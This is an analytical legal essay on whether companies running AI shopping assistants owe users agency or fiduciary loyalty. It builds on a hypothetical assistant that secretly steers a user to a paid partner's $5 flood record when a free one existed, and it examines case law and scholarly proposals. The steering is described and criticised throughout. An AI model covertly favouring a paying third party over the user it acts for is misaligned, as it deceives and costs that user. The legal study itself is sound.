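In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and $450, and picks the $450 offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn of the lower offer. Riedl and Desai write that a human agent who did this would violate the duty of loyalty. The flood-record assistant did much the same when it spent $5, within a $10 limit, on a record that was available free.

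The example shows what would be wrong with the operator's conduct if the operator were an agent. Whether it is one depends on the three conditions, and the first is the easiest to meet. Courts ask how a reasonable person would have understood what people said and did, so private intentions do not count. Kleinberger describes a landowner who writes to ask someone to act as her broker. He never replies, but he puts up a "For Sale" sign, and starting the job counts as agreeing to it.

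The flood-record user similarly asked for a search and offered up to $10 for it, and the assistant started work. The operator had built the assistant to accept such requests, so a court could treat its starting work as the operator's own conduct. The operator's marketing would count too, since a company that advertises a "personal shopping agent", as Amazon has, gives users reason to think it will act for them. The assistant being free would not matter, because agents need not be paid. California courts exclude a person who merely does someone a favour without accepting any control, but that exception seems a poor fit for a company that handles such requests as a business.

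The hidden financial tie to the partner would not help the operator deny that it had agreed to act for the user. A reasonable user would have thought the assistant was there to help them, and nothing on the screen suggested that it was selling for the partner.

The facts also fit the second condition fairly well. The money came from the user's wallet, and the assistant sought the record to answer the user's question. The user also had some control, having chosen the task and capped the price, and could have named a source to use or avoid, or withdrawn the task before payment. A person who hires a human buyer often has little more control than that.

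### Recommending and paying

The case for agency is weaker when a chatbot only gives advice. In *Agents Aren't Agents*, Cheong and colleagues argue that no agency arises when someone uses ChatGPT to research the cheapest flights, because the chatbot takes no action that affects an airline or anyone else. The user decides whether to book. The flood-record assistant does more than advise, because its payment makes the user a customer of the partner.

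Agency law may therefore treat the same steering differently depending on who completes the purchase. If the assistant had only recommended the partner's database and supplied a link, the user could have lost the same $5, but the operator would probably not have been the user's agent. The user might still argue that trust in the assistant created a fiduciary duty even without agency.

Asking the user to approve every payment, as in Variant C, would probably not stop the operator from being the user's agent, because the operator would still conduct the search and make the purchase for the user. Kleinberger's textbook has a close human parallel. A traveller named Naomi learns that her favourite guide, Yoram, is unavailable, and asks him to find and hire someone comparable. He agrees, finds a candidate, sends her the details and makes the hire after she approves. Yoram became her agent when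 he agreed to look, before she approved anyone. An operator that wanted to be only a recommender would have to let users go to the seller and pay there themselves.

Agency would also burden the user. A principal is generally bound by what an agent does within the limits the principal set, so the partner could hold the user to the $5 purchase. An agent who exceeds those limits may have to pay. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who has permission to spend $100 on a delivery, spends $150 and owes the extra $50.

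### The control objection

Genasci Smith and colleagues think judges are unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty through the common law, the rules that courts develop case by case. They write that agency requires the principal to exercise "direct control" over the agent's actions. They conclude that legislators or regulators would have to create the duty, using agency law as a model.

"Direct control" is a stricter requirement than courts usually impose. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Agent and Principal*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, a "right to control" how the agent does the work is enough, whether or not the principal uses it. Kleinberger gives the example of a client who has authorised a broker to sell her land and sign the documents, and who is about to leave on a trip around the world. Kleinberger treats the broker as her agent, even though she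 will supervise almost none of the work.

Human agents also have to fill gaps in their instructions. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a principal wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. for no more than $100. The agent may reasonably choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service if the post has been unreliable. An assistant that chose a more expensive flood record because it was more complete would be using similar discretion. The flood-record operator cannot justify its choice this way, because the partner's record was no better than the free one. Wide discretion is one reason for a duty of loyalty, since a principal who cannot spell out every wish has to rely on the agent to act in the principal's interest.

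The harder question is whether the user has any right to control the operator. The precedent most unfavourable to users is *Johnson v. Priceline.com*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 2013. DeMott describes the service at issue, Name Your Own Price, in which customers entered their dates, an area, a minimum star rating and the price they would pay for a hotel room. Priceline accepted a bid only when it could get a room for less, and it kept the difference on top of its disclosed fee without telling customers. Two customers sued, arguing that Priceline was their agent.

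The court ruled against them because customers had no say in how Priceline filled a bid once they had submitted it. The judges reasoned that limiting what a service provider may choose is different from controlling the provider. They added that the transaction was almost instantaneous, so customers had no time to give further instructions. An operator could use every step of this reasoning in the flood-record case, where the user described the item, set a maximum price and received the record within seconds.

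A court could distinguish the two cases. Priceline filled bids from its own inventory, which made it look like a seller, whereas the flood-record assistant bought from an outside business with the user's money. A user who approves payments, or who can redirect the assistant during a longer task, also keeps some control after giving the first instruction, which Priceline's customers did not.

The court's point about speed is also open to criticism. If speed decided the matter, an operator could avoid a duty of loyalty by using faster servers. The court compared Priceline's customers to bidders at an auction, but DeMott observes that an auction house can itself become a bidder's agent in a limited way. A bidder who cannot attend may leave a maximum bid with the house, which then bids for them without further instructions during the sale, even though it also represents the seller. The flood-record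 user, who left a $10 limit with an operator that had its own arrangement with a seller, is in much the same position.

*Agents Aren't Agents* raises a different problem, that the instructions of the companies behind an assistant override those of its users. Users have some influence in practice, since the models Maier and colleagues tested mostly obeyed a request to disregard sponsorship instructions. But the flood-record user did not know the assistant had such an instruction, and the operator could have written a stronger one.

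Some rules that override a user are compatible with agency. A lawyer who refuses to forge a document for a client is still the client's agent. An instruction to favour the partner differs because it serves someone else's gain, but it doesn't disprove agency either. A human buyer who secretly took orders from a seller would be a disloyal agent, and could hardly argue that the secret orders stopped him from being an agent. The operator would have a stronger argument if it could show that it had never offered users any control over sources, and that a reasonable user would have known this.

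### Terms of service that deny the relationship

An operator's terms of service might say that the operator is, or is not, the user's agent. Under section 1.02 of the Restatement, neither statement settles the matter. Kleinberger explains that courts treat a disclaimer as evidence of what the parties agreed, but will still find an agency if their actual relationship meets the conditions.

Some states give disclaimers more weight. In *New Millennium Consulting v. United Healthcare Services* (2012), which DeMott discusses, an insolvent management company owed money to a supplier of temporary workers, and the supplier sued one of the company's customers. The customer's contract with the management company said that neither was the other's agent, and a federal appeals court applying Minnesota law relied on that statement. The court also noted that the customer had no control over the management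 company and that the supplier knew exactly whom it was dealing with. A user who had never heard of the partner's $1 would lack that knowledge, so the case gives the flood-record operator only modest support.

Terms that narrow an operator's role as the user's agent may protect it better than terms that deny it is an agent at all. In *Kohler v. Leslie Hindman*, another case in DeMott's chapter, the owners of a painting attributed to Théodore Rousseau gave it to an auction house to sell. Before the sale, the house privately promised a collector that he could return the painting if an expert later doubted that Rousseau had painted it. The collector bought it and later returned it. The house was clearly the owners' agent, but their contract let it cancel a sale at its sole discretion in some circumstances. The court held that this discretion covered the private promise and that the house had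 no duty to tell the owners about it.

An operator could try the same approach by reserving the right to choose sources at its sole discretion. The comparison is imperfect because the painting's owners had made a contract about a particular sale, whereas a user typically accepts general terms long before any purchase. A court might also doubt that a company hired to find a record can exclude the choice of source from its duties, since that choice is most of the job. Narrowing those duties is legally separate from getting the principal's consent to a conflict of interest, which requires much fuller disclosure.

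Terms can also matter after a user has proved agency. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that AI companies often use them to require private arbitration, bar group lawsuits and cap damages. When $5 is at stake, losing the right to sue as a group may hurt a user more than any statement about agency in the terms.

### Several companies behind one assistant

Cheong and colleagues mainly argue that agency law assumes two parties, a principal and an agent, but several companies shape what an assistant does. They set out five ways to assign the legal roles, one of which uses a subagent, someone an agent appoints to do part of the principal's work.

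| User | Assistant | Company | Result in the flood-record case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Agent | No role | Only the software would owe loyalty |
| Principal | Subagent | Agent | The operator and the software would both owe loyalty |
| Principal | No separate role | Agent | The operator would owe loyalty |
| Third party | Agent | Principal | The assistant would represent the operator, with the user as a customer |
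| No role | No role | No role | Nobody would owe an agent's loyalty |

The first two fail because software isn't a person. A subagent must also be personally liable to the principal and put the principal's interests ahead of those of the agent who appointed it. Cheong and colleagues argue that an assistant can meet neither requirement. The fourth describes an airline's own booking assistant, which customers can see belongs to the airline. The flood-record operator earned money from the partner as a salesman would, but it presented itself to the user as a helper, and courts judge agreement by that outward presentation.

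The paper puts some assistants in the last row on doubtful grounds. Its example is Cursor, a programming assistant, updating a user's blog. The paper finds no agency because Cursor acts under the user's name instead of its own. But human agents often do the same. Kleinberger's land broker signs documents for the owner, and a shareholder's proxy casts the shareholder's votes.

That leaves the third row, which Cheong and colleagues themselves adopt for an imaginary company that uses AI agents to pitch new writers' books to publishers. They conclude that the company would have to be the writers' agent and take full responsibility for what its software did. They say the number of companies involved makes undivided loyalty impossible, but human agents also depend on suppliers. An investment adviser who rents software from another firm still owes loyalty to the client.

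The flood-record user dealt with the operator, so the operator is the natural candidate for the user's agent. A separate developer never agreed to do anything for this user, so agency law would probably not apply to it, even in Variant D, where the developer's training created the preference. The operator's status would be the same in Variant D as in the basic case, because agency depends on what the operator undertook to do, not on where the preference came from.

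### What courts have decided

No known ruling decides whether a company running an AI assistant is its user's agent. *Moffatt* concerned a chatbot that represented the airline, so it supports holding a company responsible for its software but does not show that the company acts for the user. *Priceline* concerned an ordinary booking website, years before AI assistants could shop.

The closest recent case is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which McCarthy (2026) describes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Perplexity makes a web browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon sued under a federal anti-hacking law, and a lower court ordered Perplexity to stop. On August 4, 2026, the appeals court for the western states set that order aside. It reasoned that the assistant was "a tool, not a person" and that the user was the one who entered Amazon's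 computers. The judges noted that there was little or no case law on responsibility for AI agents. They limited their decision to computer access and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts.

Operators may still cite the decision to argue that an assistant is merely the user's tool and that the operator acts for nobody. The facts of the case make that argument difficult for a hosted assistant. Perplexity's browser ran on the user's machine, and Perplexity did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. But the flood-record assistant ran on the operator's servers and requested the record from there. Zefang Wu notes that the judges left open whether a company's control over its assistant could change the result on different facts. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, expects courts to look more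 closely at what such companies do for their users. He warns that the point at which the company becomes the legally responsible party is undefined.

Wu proposes to draw that line by asking whose purpose the assistant was serving. A company would share the user's permission to enter a website while its assistant carried out the user's task, but would lose it once the company used the visit for its own ends. The flood-record purchase served both the user, who wanted a record, and the operator, who wanted it to come from the partner. In a dispute over computer access, a court would have to decide which purpose counted. Agency law can take account of both, because a person who accepts a task for someone else and then uses it for private gain is still an agent, and has breached the duty that came with the task.

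## Whether the user's trust can make the operator a fiduciary

Even if a court follows *Priceline* and decides that the operator was never the user's agent, the operator could still owe the user loyalty. Courts sometimes find that one person became another's fiduciary through their dealings. This argument could also cover an assistant that only recommends a source, because it doesn't depend on who completes the purchase.

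### Fiduciaries by role and on the facts

Some people are fiduciaries because of the role they hold. A trustee owes loyalty from the day the trust begins, and so does an agent once the agency exists. Other relationships become fiduciary because of what happens within them. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that the company behind an AI assistant fits no recognised role, so its status has to depend on the facts. Four facts usually matter:

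- **Undertaking.** One party has agreed, in words or by conduct, to act in the other's interest.
- **Discretion.** That party makes choices that affect the other's interests.
- **Vulnerability.** The other party cannot adequately check those choices or protect themselves against bad ones.
- **Reasonable reliance.** The other party depends on the undertaking, and a sensible person in their position would do so too.

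Discretion and vulnerability are easy to show in the flood-record case, because the operator's assistant chose among three sources and the user saw neither the other two nor the $1. But these facts are not enough to make the operator a fiduciary. Lange points out that an employer also has discretion over matters central to an employee's welfare, and employers are not generally their employees' fiduciaries. The dispute would be about whether the operator undertook to act for the user and whether the user could reasonably rely on that.

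Courts disagree about whether trust can create a fiduciary duty without an undertaking. In *Mobil Oil v. Rubenfeld* (1972), a New York court described a fiduciary relationship as one "founded on trust or confidence reposed by one person" in another. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove quotes the passage in TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties*. Read literally, it would make a mechanic a fiduciary for any customer who trusts them. Canada's Supreme Court held in *Galambos v. Perez* (2009), which Clover Alcolea cites, that power over a dependent person does not create the duty without an undertaking, although conduct can imply one. The UK's highest court has since called trust "the consequence, and not the cause, of a fiduciary duty", a passage that CMS's *Secret commissions* quotes.

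On the stricter view, the user's trust alone cannot make the operator a fiduciary, but it can help show what the operator led people to expect. Even in New York, a user would be wise to try to prove an undertaking as well as trust, since a court that asks only about trust would be unlikely to object to the additional proof.

### Balkin's information fiduciaries

Legal scholars applied fiduciary ideas to online companies long before assistants could shop. Solove traces the idea to a 2001 article by Ian Kerr, but the best-known version comes from Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale. In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, Balkin (2014) notes that lawyers, doctors and accountants may not use a client's secrets against the client, and he proposes a similar duty for some online companies that would apply even without a contractual promise. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*,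 Balkin (2015) argues for this duty on the grounds that these companies keep their operations secret while encouraging people to trust them, and that users cannot monitor what happens to the information they hand over.

Under Balkin's proposal, an online service's duties would depend on the kind of trust and dependence it encourages. He did not want to treat Facebook like a psychotherapist, and the limits on self-dealing might be looser than a doctor's. A company's size would not determine whether its service is a fiduciary, and a search function alone would not make it one.

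Balkin's proposal only partly fits the flood-record case because it concerns personal information, while the user's complaint is about money. His duty would apply directly if the operator had used its knowledge that someone was about to buy a house to work out how much they would pay. An instruction to favour the partner for every user involves much less personal information. But Balkin's reasons for the duty still fit well, since the operator kept the instruction secret and the user could not monitor the choice.

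Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, attacked the proposal when it had wide support and almost no critics. *Symposium* summarizes their main objections, using Facebook as its example. They argue that Facebook's directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests will often conflict with those of users because only advertisers pay. They also argue that Facebook supplies access to a communications network, whereas doctors and lawyers supply individual judgment. A lawyer needs a client's secrets to do the job, but Facebook collects personal data as a condition of access. Khan and Pozen feared that the fiduciary label would distract lawmakers from Facebook's business model and market dominance, which they saw as the main source of harm.

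The argument about shareholders has the clearest answer. Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, explains that corporate law in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to pursue the company's interests within the law. If the company owes its users loyalty, its directors must see that it complies. Directors who deliberately make it break that duty can be personally liable, even if the breach was profitable. Tuch adds that financial companies with shareholders have long owed duties to customers, and that no court or regulator in that industry has identified the conflict Khan and Pozen describe. If a court found that the flood-record operator owed users loyalty, the operator therefore could not use its shareholders' interests as a defence.

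Tuch's reply is less complete on incentives. He argues that self-interest does not rule out fiduciary status, and that the duty may be most valuable where people would otherwise serve themselves. That is true if somebody enforces the duty, but a user who never learns about the $1 cannot sue over it, and the operator still has a reason to take the payment. Balkin (2020), in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, agrees with Tuch about shareholders but accepts that the duty would transform existing business models. An operator funded by subscriptions could give up its partner payments fairly easily, but one funded by commissions might have to start charging users.

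Khan and Pozen's point about individual judgment is much weaker now that assistants can shop. An assistant that compares three databases and picks one for a particular user is making a judgment for that user, which requires information about what the user wants.

### Marks on what courts could already find

Balkin's proposal never took hold in the courts. During the debate over Khan and Pozen's article, LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties* observed that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary under the common law, and recommended the idea as a model for legislation instead. Marks (2026), in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, thinks that courts can do more with AI systems than they did with platforms. His argument has five premises:

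1. Fiduciary law has always required a defined purpose, real delegation by the person it protects, and vulnerability that comes from trust. Digital platforms lack these, which is why the earlier proposal failed.
2. AI systems cultivate all three, because companies market them as advisers, therapists, agents and companions.
3. Common-law courts have long recognised new fiduciary relationships by examining the facts of each one.
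4. With an AI system, the facts to examine are how the company markets it, how it is designed, how it presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it.
5. Where those facts establish the relationship, the deployer owes loyalty, care and confidentiality within the scope of what the system took on.

Marks concludes that courts can start imposing fiduciary duties without new legislation. He adds that companies should not be able to escape these duties through standard terms of service.

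The earlier proposal may have failed for a different reason, since a legal idea can also fail because nobody brings the right case. But the argument depends only on the claim that a delegated task differs from membership of a social network. The flood-record case supports this claim because the user set a defined purpose, let the assistant choose the source and spend up to $10, and had to trust the result.

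The claim about AI systems in general is too broad to settle any particular case, because a company can sell the same model as a therapist or as a spelling checker. Marks allows for this by placing systems on a spectrum, from those that companies deliberately market in traditional fiduciary roles to those that users treat as authorities even though they were never presented that way.

Genasci Smith and colleagues' objection about control doesn't rebut Marks's argument, because his argument doesn't rely on agency. A better reason for caution is that fiduciary law allows judges to recognise new relationships but doesn't oblige them to. In June 2026 Marks spoke at NYU School of Law and GliaNet Alliance's workshop *Fiduciary Duties and AI* (2026), on a panel that was still asking when AI systems should be fiduciaries and whether the duties were too weak or too strong for them.

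The newest part of Marks's argument is that an assistant can create the duty through its own words. Suppose the flood-record assistant replies, "I'll find the best source for you." No employee wrote that sentence, but the operator offers the assistant to users and profits when they believe it. Holding the operator to such statements seems fair when the assistant makes them routinely, but less fair when a user has spent an hour coaxing the assistant into calling itself a fiduciary. The other facts Marks considers would help a court tell the two cases apart, because nothing in the marketing or design would support the coaxed statement and few people would reasonably rely on it.

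The limit on scope also makes the duty less burdensome for an operator. An operator that finds a flood record for a user would owe loyalty in choosing the source, where the $1 it earns creates a conflict, but it would not become the user's lawyer for the house purchase.

### Lange on undertakings made through design

Lange derives a similar duty from what companies control. A developer decides how an assistant is trained, what personality it has and what it remembers, and can change any of these later. Users cannot inspect those decisions, and leaving the service does not undo harm already done. Over weeks and months of use, they share more information and build up a history with the assistant, which makes them more dependent on the developer's judgment.

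None of this would be enough without an undertaking, and Lange argues that the developer gives one through the assistant's design. An assistant built for advice or support expresses attentiveness, constancy and concern for the user's interests, and so invites the user to rely on it. On this view, a contract term denying any duty does not cancel the undertaking, because the product repeats it in every conversation.

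Three things indicate how strong the undertaking is: what the assistant is for, how much disclosure and personalisation it invites, and how long it is designed to keep people using it. All three would indicate a weak undertaking for a tool meant for a single session. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant qualifies in ordinary use if someone has used it for months, given it standing preferences and trusted it with personal details. Once an assistant qualifies, all the fiduciary duties apply, though they demand more of a companion than of an office tool.

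The argument is weakest where it infers an undertaking from the assistant's caring manner. Hotel receptionists are also attentive, and guests do not usually conclude that the hotel has promised to put their interests ahead of its own. The inference is stronger when the assistant also makes a decision for the user, as the flood-record assistant did, because the user then has some reason to ask whose interests will guide that decision.

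Lange's account also fits long relationships better than one-off tasks. If the flood-record user had signed up that morning, there would be little shared history to support a duty, but they would still lose the same $5 as someone who had used the assistant for a year. Marks's emphasis on the delegated task fits a new user better.

In Variant D, where the preference arose in training, Lange's account could impose a duty of loyalty on a company when agency law probably would not. He uses "developer" for whoever exercises the relevant control, and would require a party that decides how an assistant is trained to make those decisions loyally. A developer separate from the operator might then owe some duty to users it never dealt with. However, it is harder to say what that developer undertook if the user knew only the operator's brand.

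Marks and Lange also make different kinds of claim. Lange offers standards for how companies should organise themselves, and says that his framework does not provide individual legal remedies. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, likewise argues that human-like, adviser-like design should bring fiduciary responsibilities, but says that conversational AI currently has no fiduciary duty to users. A judge could draw on either argument, but a user could not accurately cite either as existing law.

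### Objective standards for software without intentions

An operator could object that an undertaking requires a decision and disloyalty requires a bad motive, and that its software is capable of neither. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, answer that the law often judges people by outward standards rather than by their intentions. A court interpreting a contract asks what a reasonable person would have understood, and a driver who causes an accident cannot escape liability by having meant well. Ayres and Balkin would apply such standards to AI programs and place responsibility on the people and companies that use them.

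They add that replacing a human with an AI program should not lower anyone's duty. A company whose program performs a fiduciary's functions must meet the fiduciary's standard, which they describe as the highest level of care. On this view, the operator in Variant D could not defend itself merely by showing that no employee had wanted to favour the partner, although a court would still have to decide which duty the accidental preference had broken.

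But Ayres and Balkin do not explain when a program is performing a fiduciary's functions, and Marks criticises them for assuming an answer. Their rule works best where a human used to do the same job. If a company replaces its human advisers with a bot, the bot can be judged against the advisers' duties. The flood-record assistant has no single human counterpart. It resembles a researcher the user hired, who might well owe the user loyalty, but also a shop assistant recommending a product, who ordinarily would not.

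### Sellers and free services

Shops also invite trust. A diner may rely completely on a sommelier's advice about wine, but few people would expect the sommelier to ignore the restaurant's interest in selling it. The UK Supreme Court used the same example in 2025 when it ruled that car dealers owe customers no duty of loyalty in arranging their loans, as One Essex Court reports. If trust alone made a seller a fiduciary, sellers in much of ordinary commerce would have to put every customer's interests before their own, and could hardly operate.

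The objection defeats any argument that rests on trust alone. It is weaker against an argument that the operator undertook to be loyal, because a customer can normally see that a seller is dealing on its own account, whereas the flood-record operator appeared to be choosing among other people's products for the user. The operator's secrecy about the $1 does not prove that it gave such an undertaking, since a seller can deceive a customer without being the customer's fiduciary. But it does mean the operator cannot say the user knew about its interest and accepted it.

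Another objection is that people who use a free service should expect it to earn money, probably from sellers. If a reasonable user would have known that the partner was paying, a user could not reasonably have relied on undivided loyalty.

Some evidence suggests that people know less about such arrangements than the objection assumes. Khan and Pozen cite surveys in which more than two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know that the company collected data to classify their interests and traits, and an overwhelming majority did not want personalised advertisements. These surveys are only indirect evidence about people who ask an assistant to buy something, because they are several years old and concern a social network's use of data, and anyone who sees an advertisement in ChatGPT knows that sellers pay OpenAI.

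Knowing that sellers pay for space beside an answer is different from knowing that they pay to affect the answer. OpenAI has promised to keep ads separate from answers, so a user could expect the company to earn money from sellers and still reasonably expect an unbiased recommendation. A better survey would show people an operator's real advertising, describe a task like the flood-record search, and ask whether they thought payment might affect the assistant's choice of source.

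Relying on users' expectations also carries a risk. If every operator steered users towards paid sources for long enough, people would come to expect it, and operators could then argue that nobody relied on them to be loyal. Courts can partly avoid this by also considering what the particular operator told its users.

### Three systems with the same request

Suppose that three systems receive the flood-record request, and that each steers the user to the partner's database for the operator's $1.

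The case for a fiduciary duty is weakest for a general chatbot that its operator advertises for answering questions and drafting text. The chatbot recommends the partner and gives a link, and the user decides whether to pay. The operator has undertaken to answer questions, but not to put the user's interests first. Months of personal conversations would bring the chatbot within Lange's account, but a court that insists on an undertaking would probably want more. Such a court could find an undertaking, even though the user made the payment, if the operator invited users to leave such choices to the chatbot and the chatbot then told this user that it would pick whichever source suited them best.

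A shopping assistant advertised as working for the user is a borderline case, and the outcome may depend on who operates it. The advertising is evidence of an undertaking, and the assistant may know its users well. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, for example, draws on a person's full shopping history, preferences and audio data, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues. But people know that Amazon is a shop, and a reasonable customer expects a shop to promote its own goods. An independent company with no goods of its own would find it harder to argue that users should have expected it to favour a seller.

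The wording of the advertising would matter too. "Your personal shopping agent" could pass for a slogan, but "we compare every source and choose the best value for you" describes a service that the flood-record operator did not provide. An independent operator that made such a specific promise would probably be a fiduciary under Marks's approach. It probably would not be one if the assistant introduced itself as the partner's sales assistant, because the user would then know whom the assistant represented.

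The case for a fiduciary duty is strongest for financial adviser bots. If the company behind the bot already owes clients loyalty as an investment adviser, the duty comes with that role, so the client need not prove the four facts. Under Ayres and Balkin's principle, the company could not escape the duty by giving the work to software. A company without that status could still become a fiduciary on the facts if its bot asked about a person's income, debts and plans and then told them what to do with their savings. Such a bot does a job that fiduciaries have traditionally done, and people often use one because they cannot judge the advice themselves.

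The operator would no longer be a fiduciary if the bot only performed calculations, such as monthly loan payments, and left the decision to the user. The duty also depends on the task. If a user asks whether to put their savings into a particular house, its flood history is part of the advice, so the operator's duty covers the choice of database. If the same user asks the bot to order dinner, the duty probably doesn't cover the operator's commission from a restaurant, unless the operator has also offered to look after the user's everyday spending.

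## What a duty of loyalty forbids and what a breach costs

Suppose a court finds that the flood-record operator owes its user loyalty, either as the user's agent or because of what it led the user to expect. The court must then decide what the operator did wrong and how much it must pay. The user lost up to $5 and the operator gained only $1. In Variant A, where only the partner's record was complete, the user lost nothing.

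Section 8.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement states the general rule that an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the agency. The next four sections forbid particular kinds of conduct.

| Section | What an agent may not do | How an operator might do it |
|---|---|---|
| 8.02 | Take a material benefit from someone else in connection with the principal's business | Accept $1 from the partner for the user's purchase |
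| 8.03 | Deal with the principal as the other side, or on the other side's behalf | Sell the user a record from a database the operator owns |
| 8.04 | Compete with the principal or help the principal's competitors | Help a rival buyer bid for the same house |
| 8.05 | Use the principal's property or confidential information for itself or for others | Tell estate agents which house the user is considering |

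Section 8.02 describes the flood-record case almost exactly. The operator might argue that $1 is too little to be a material benefit, but it would earn $2 million from two million purchases under the same contract.

Read literally, Section 8.04 forbids an assistant from helping two people who want the same house, which the assistant of any company with millions of users will sometimes do. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work. A court could avoid much of this problem by limiting the operator's duty to the search itself, because two buyers can usually read the same flood record without harming each other.

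### Conflicts, profits and carelessness

English judges divide the duty of loyalty into two main rules. Under the conflict rule, fiduciaries must avoid situations where their own interest may conflict with their duty. Under the profit rule, they must hand over any profit they make from their position. Neither rule applies if the principal has given informed consent.

The operator broke the conflict rule before anyone bought a record, because it was choosing databases for users while it had a contract that paid it for the partner's sales. It broke the profit rule later, when it kept the $1. If the partner had gone bankrupt before paying, the operator would still have had a conflict but would have made no profit. If there had been no contract and the partner had sent an unexpected $1 in thanks, the operator would have profited without having a conflict when the assistant made its choice.

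Judges disagree about how separate the profit rule is. In *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners* (2025), Lord Briggs wrote for a majority of the UK Supreme Court that it is a duty in its own right, and that the profit belongs to the principal from the moment the fiduciary receives it, even if the fiduciary did nothing else wrong. Lord Leggatt thought the rule's name misleading, according to the court's summary. In his view, the true rule is that fiduciaries must not exploit property, information or opportunities that belong to the principal.

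The profit rule doesn't cover everything a fiduciary earns. In Lord Briggs's example, the director of a car company can bet on horses after work and keep the winnings, but the director of a racing stable can't keep winnings from bets based on what he learned at work. The flood-record operator can also sell unrelated services, or charge users a subscription they have agreed to.

The duty of care is about competence. Lange says a fiduciary must bring informed judgment to decisions and make the effort to learn when something needs attention. An assistant that bought the record for the wrong house would show a lack of care even if its operator had no tie to the seller. But an operator with a hidden tie may be disloyal even if its assistant searched thoroughly. A user claiming for carelessness normally has to prove a loss, but a user claiming a fiduciary's profit does not.

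Courts apply the conflict and profit rules strictly because they distrust people who face temptation. In a passage that Lord Briggs quotes, Lord Herschell explained in 1896 that the rules rest less on morality than on the danger that, "human nature being what it is", a fiduciary will follow interest instead of duty. The managers who signed the contract with the partner and approved the instruction may well have felt that temptation, even though the software does not.

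### Helpful, obedient and still disloyal

Riedl and Desai list three goals that AI companies already train their models towards: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The flood-record assistant would do well on all three, because it completed the task, gave a true answer about the house and produced nothing offensive or dangerous. Riedl and Desai's description of honesty covers the accuracy of a model's answers and of what it says about its own abilities, but not who pays the operator. They want developers to expand honesty and harmlessness to include loyalty.

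Obedience is also a separate duty from loyalty. Section 8.09 of the Restatement requires agents to follow the principal's lawful instructions and stay within their authority. The assistant did both, since it found the record within the $10 limit. Riedl and Desai give an example with a human agent, whose principal is willing to spend $10,000 on 100 widgets. The agent buys them for $9,000, charges the principal $10,000 and keeps the difference. The principal gets the right goods at the expected price, but the agent is disloyal.

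An assistant can also disobey a user without being disloyal. Suppose the user had asked for free sources only, but the assistant paid the independent database $2 because the public record looked unreliable. The assistant would have exceeded its authority, though the operator would have gained nothing. Training the assistant to follow instructions more exactly would prevent that mistake. The same training would not help in the flood-record case, and could make the steering worse, because there the assistant was also following an instruction from its operator.

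### Honest fiduciaries who still had to pay

An English family dispute shows how strict the profit rule can be. Tom Boardman was the lawyer for a trust that owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a struggling textile company. In December 1956, he and Tom Phipps, a member of the family, represented the trust at the company's annual meeting. They left convinced that the company would improve only if someone bought a controlling stake.

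The trustees were not going to do so. As the Court of Appeal explained in *Phipps v Boardman* (1965), the will allowed them to invest only in approved securities, and one of them, an accountant named Fox, had rejected the idea anyway. Boardman and Phipps therefore bid with their own money. Fox testified that he was "only too glad" about this, according to the judgment in *Phipps v Boardman* (1966) by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court.

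The plan made the trust £47,000 on its shares and the two men £75,000 on theirs. Phipps's brother John, who was entitled to 5/18 of the estate, sued for the same fraction of their profit and won. Three of the five judges in the House of Lords held the two men liable because the men had, without fully informed consent, used information and an opportunity that came to them while acting for the trust. Their honesty and the trust's gain were no defence, although the courts let them keep a generous payment for their work.

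Lord Upjohn dissented. He thought a conflict must be a real and sensible possibility, and he saw none because the trustees were never going to buy the shares. His view would not help the operator in the basic flood-record case, where payment for choosing one of three databases creates an obvious conflict.

*FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014) is a closer precedent for a shopping assistant, because the seller paid the buyer's agent. A group of investors hired Cedar, a hotel consultancy, to negotiate their purchase of the company that held the Monte Carlo Grand Hotel. The investors paid €211.5 million in December 2004. Three months earlier, the seller had agreed to pay Cedar €10 million if the sale went through. The trial judge found that Cedar had not obtained the investors' fully informed consent to this, and ordered it to hand over the €10 million.

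By the time the case reached the UK Supreme Court, Cedar no longer disputed that it owed the investors the money. The court had to decide whether they owned the commission itself or only had a claim for an equal sum. It held that Cedar had received the €10 million on trust for them, so the money was theirs from the start.

The court also thought it quite likely that a seller willing to pay €10 million in secret would have accepted a lower price, possibly €201.5 million, without that expense. The trial judge had refused to assume this without evidence. The commission in the flood-record case is 20% of the price, compared with less than 5% for the hotel. But a database usually charges everyone its listed price, so a user would need evidence that the partner had raised its price to cover commissions.

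### The reply that nothing would have changed

The operator's most likely defence is that its assistant would have chosen the partner even without the commercial tie. The defendants in *Rukhadze* made a similar argument. They had worked for a business that was recovering the assets of a wealthy Georgian who died in 2008, and they left and took the opportunity for themselves. The trial judge put their profit at $179 million, let them keep 25% for their work and skill, and ordered them to pay about $134 million. They asked the UK Supreme Court to change the law so that they could keep any profit they could also have made without a breach, for instance by resigning earlier.

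All seven judges refused. Lord Briggs reasoned that such a defence would weaken the deterrent, and that the answer would often depend on facts the fiduciary knew better than the principal. This matters for AI assistants because, even after a well-designed audit, it can be very hard to show that the tie caused a particular purchase. On Lord Briggs's approach, the user could claim the $1 by showing only that the operator earned it by carrying out the user's errand.

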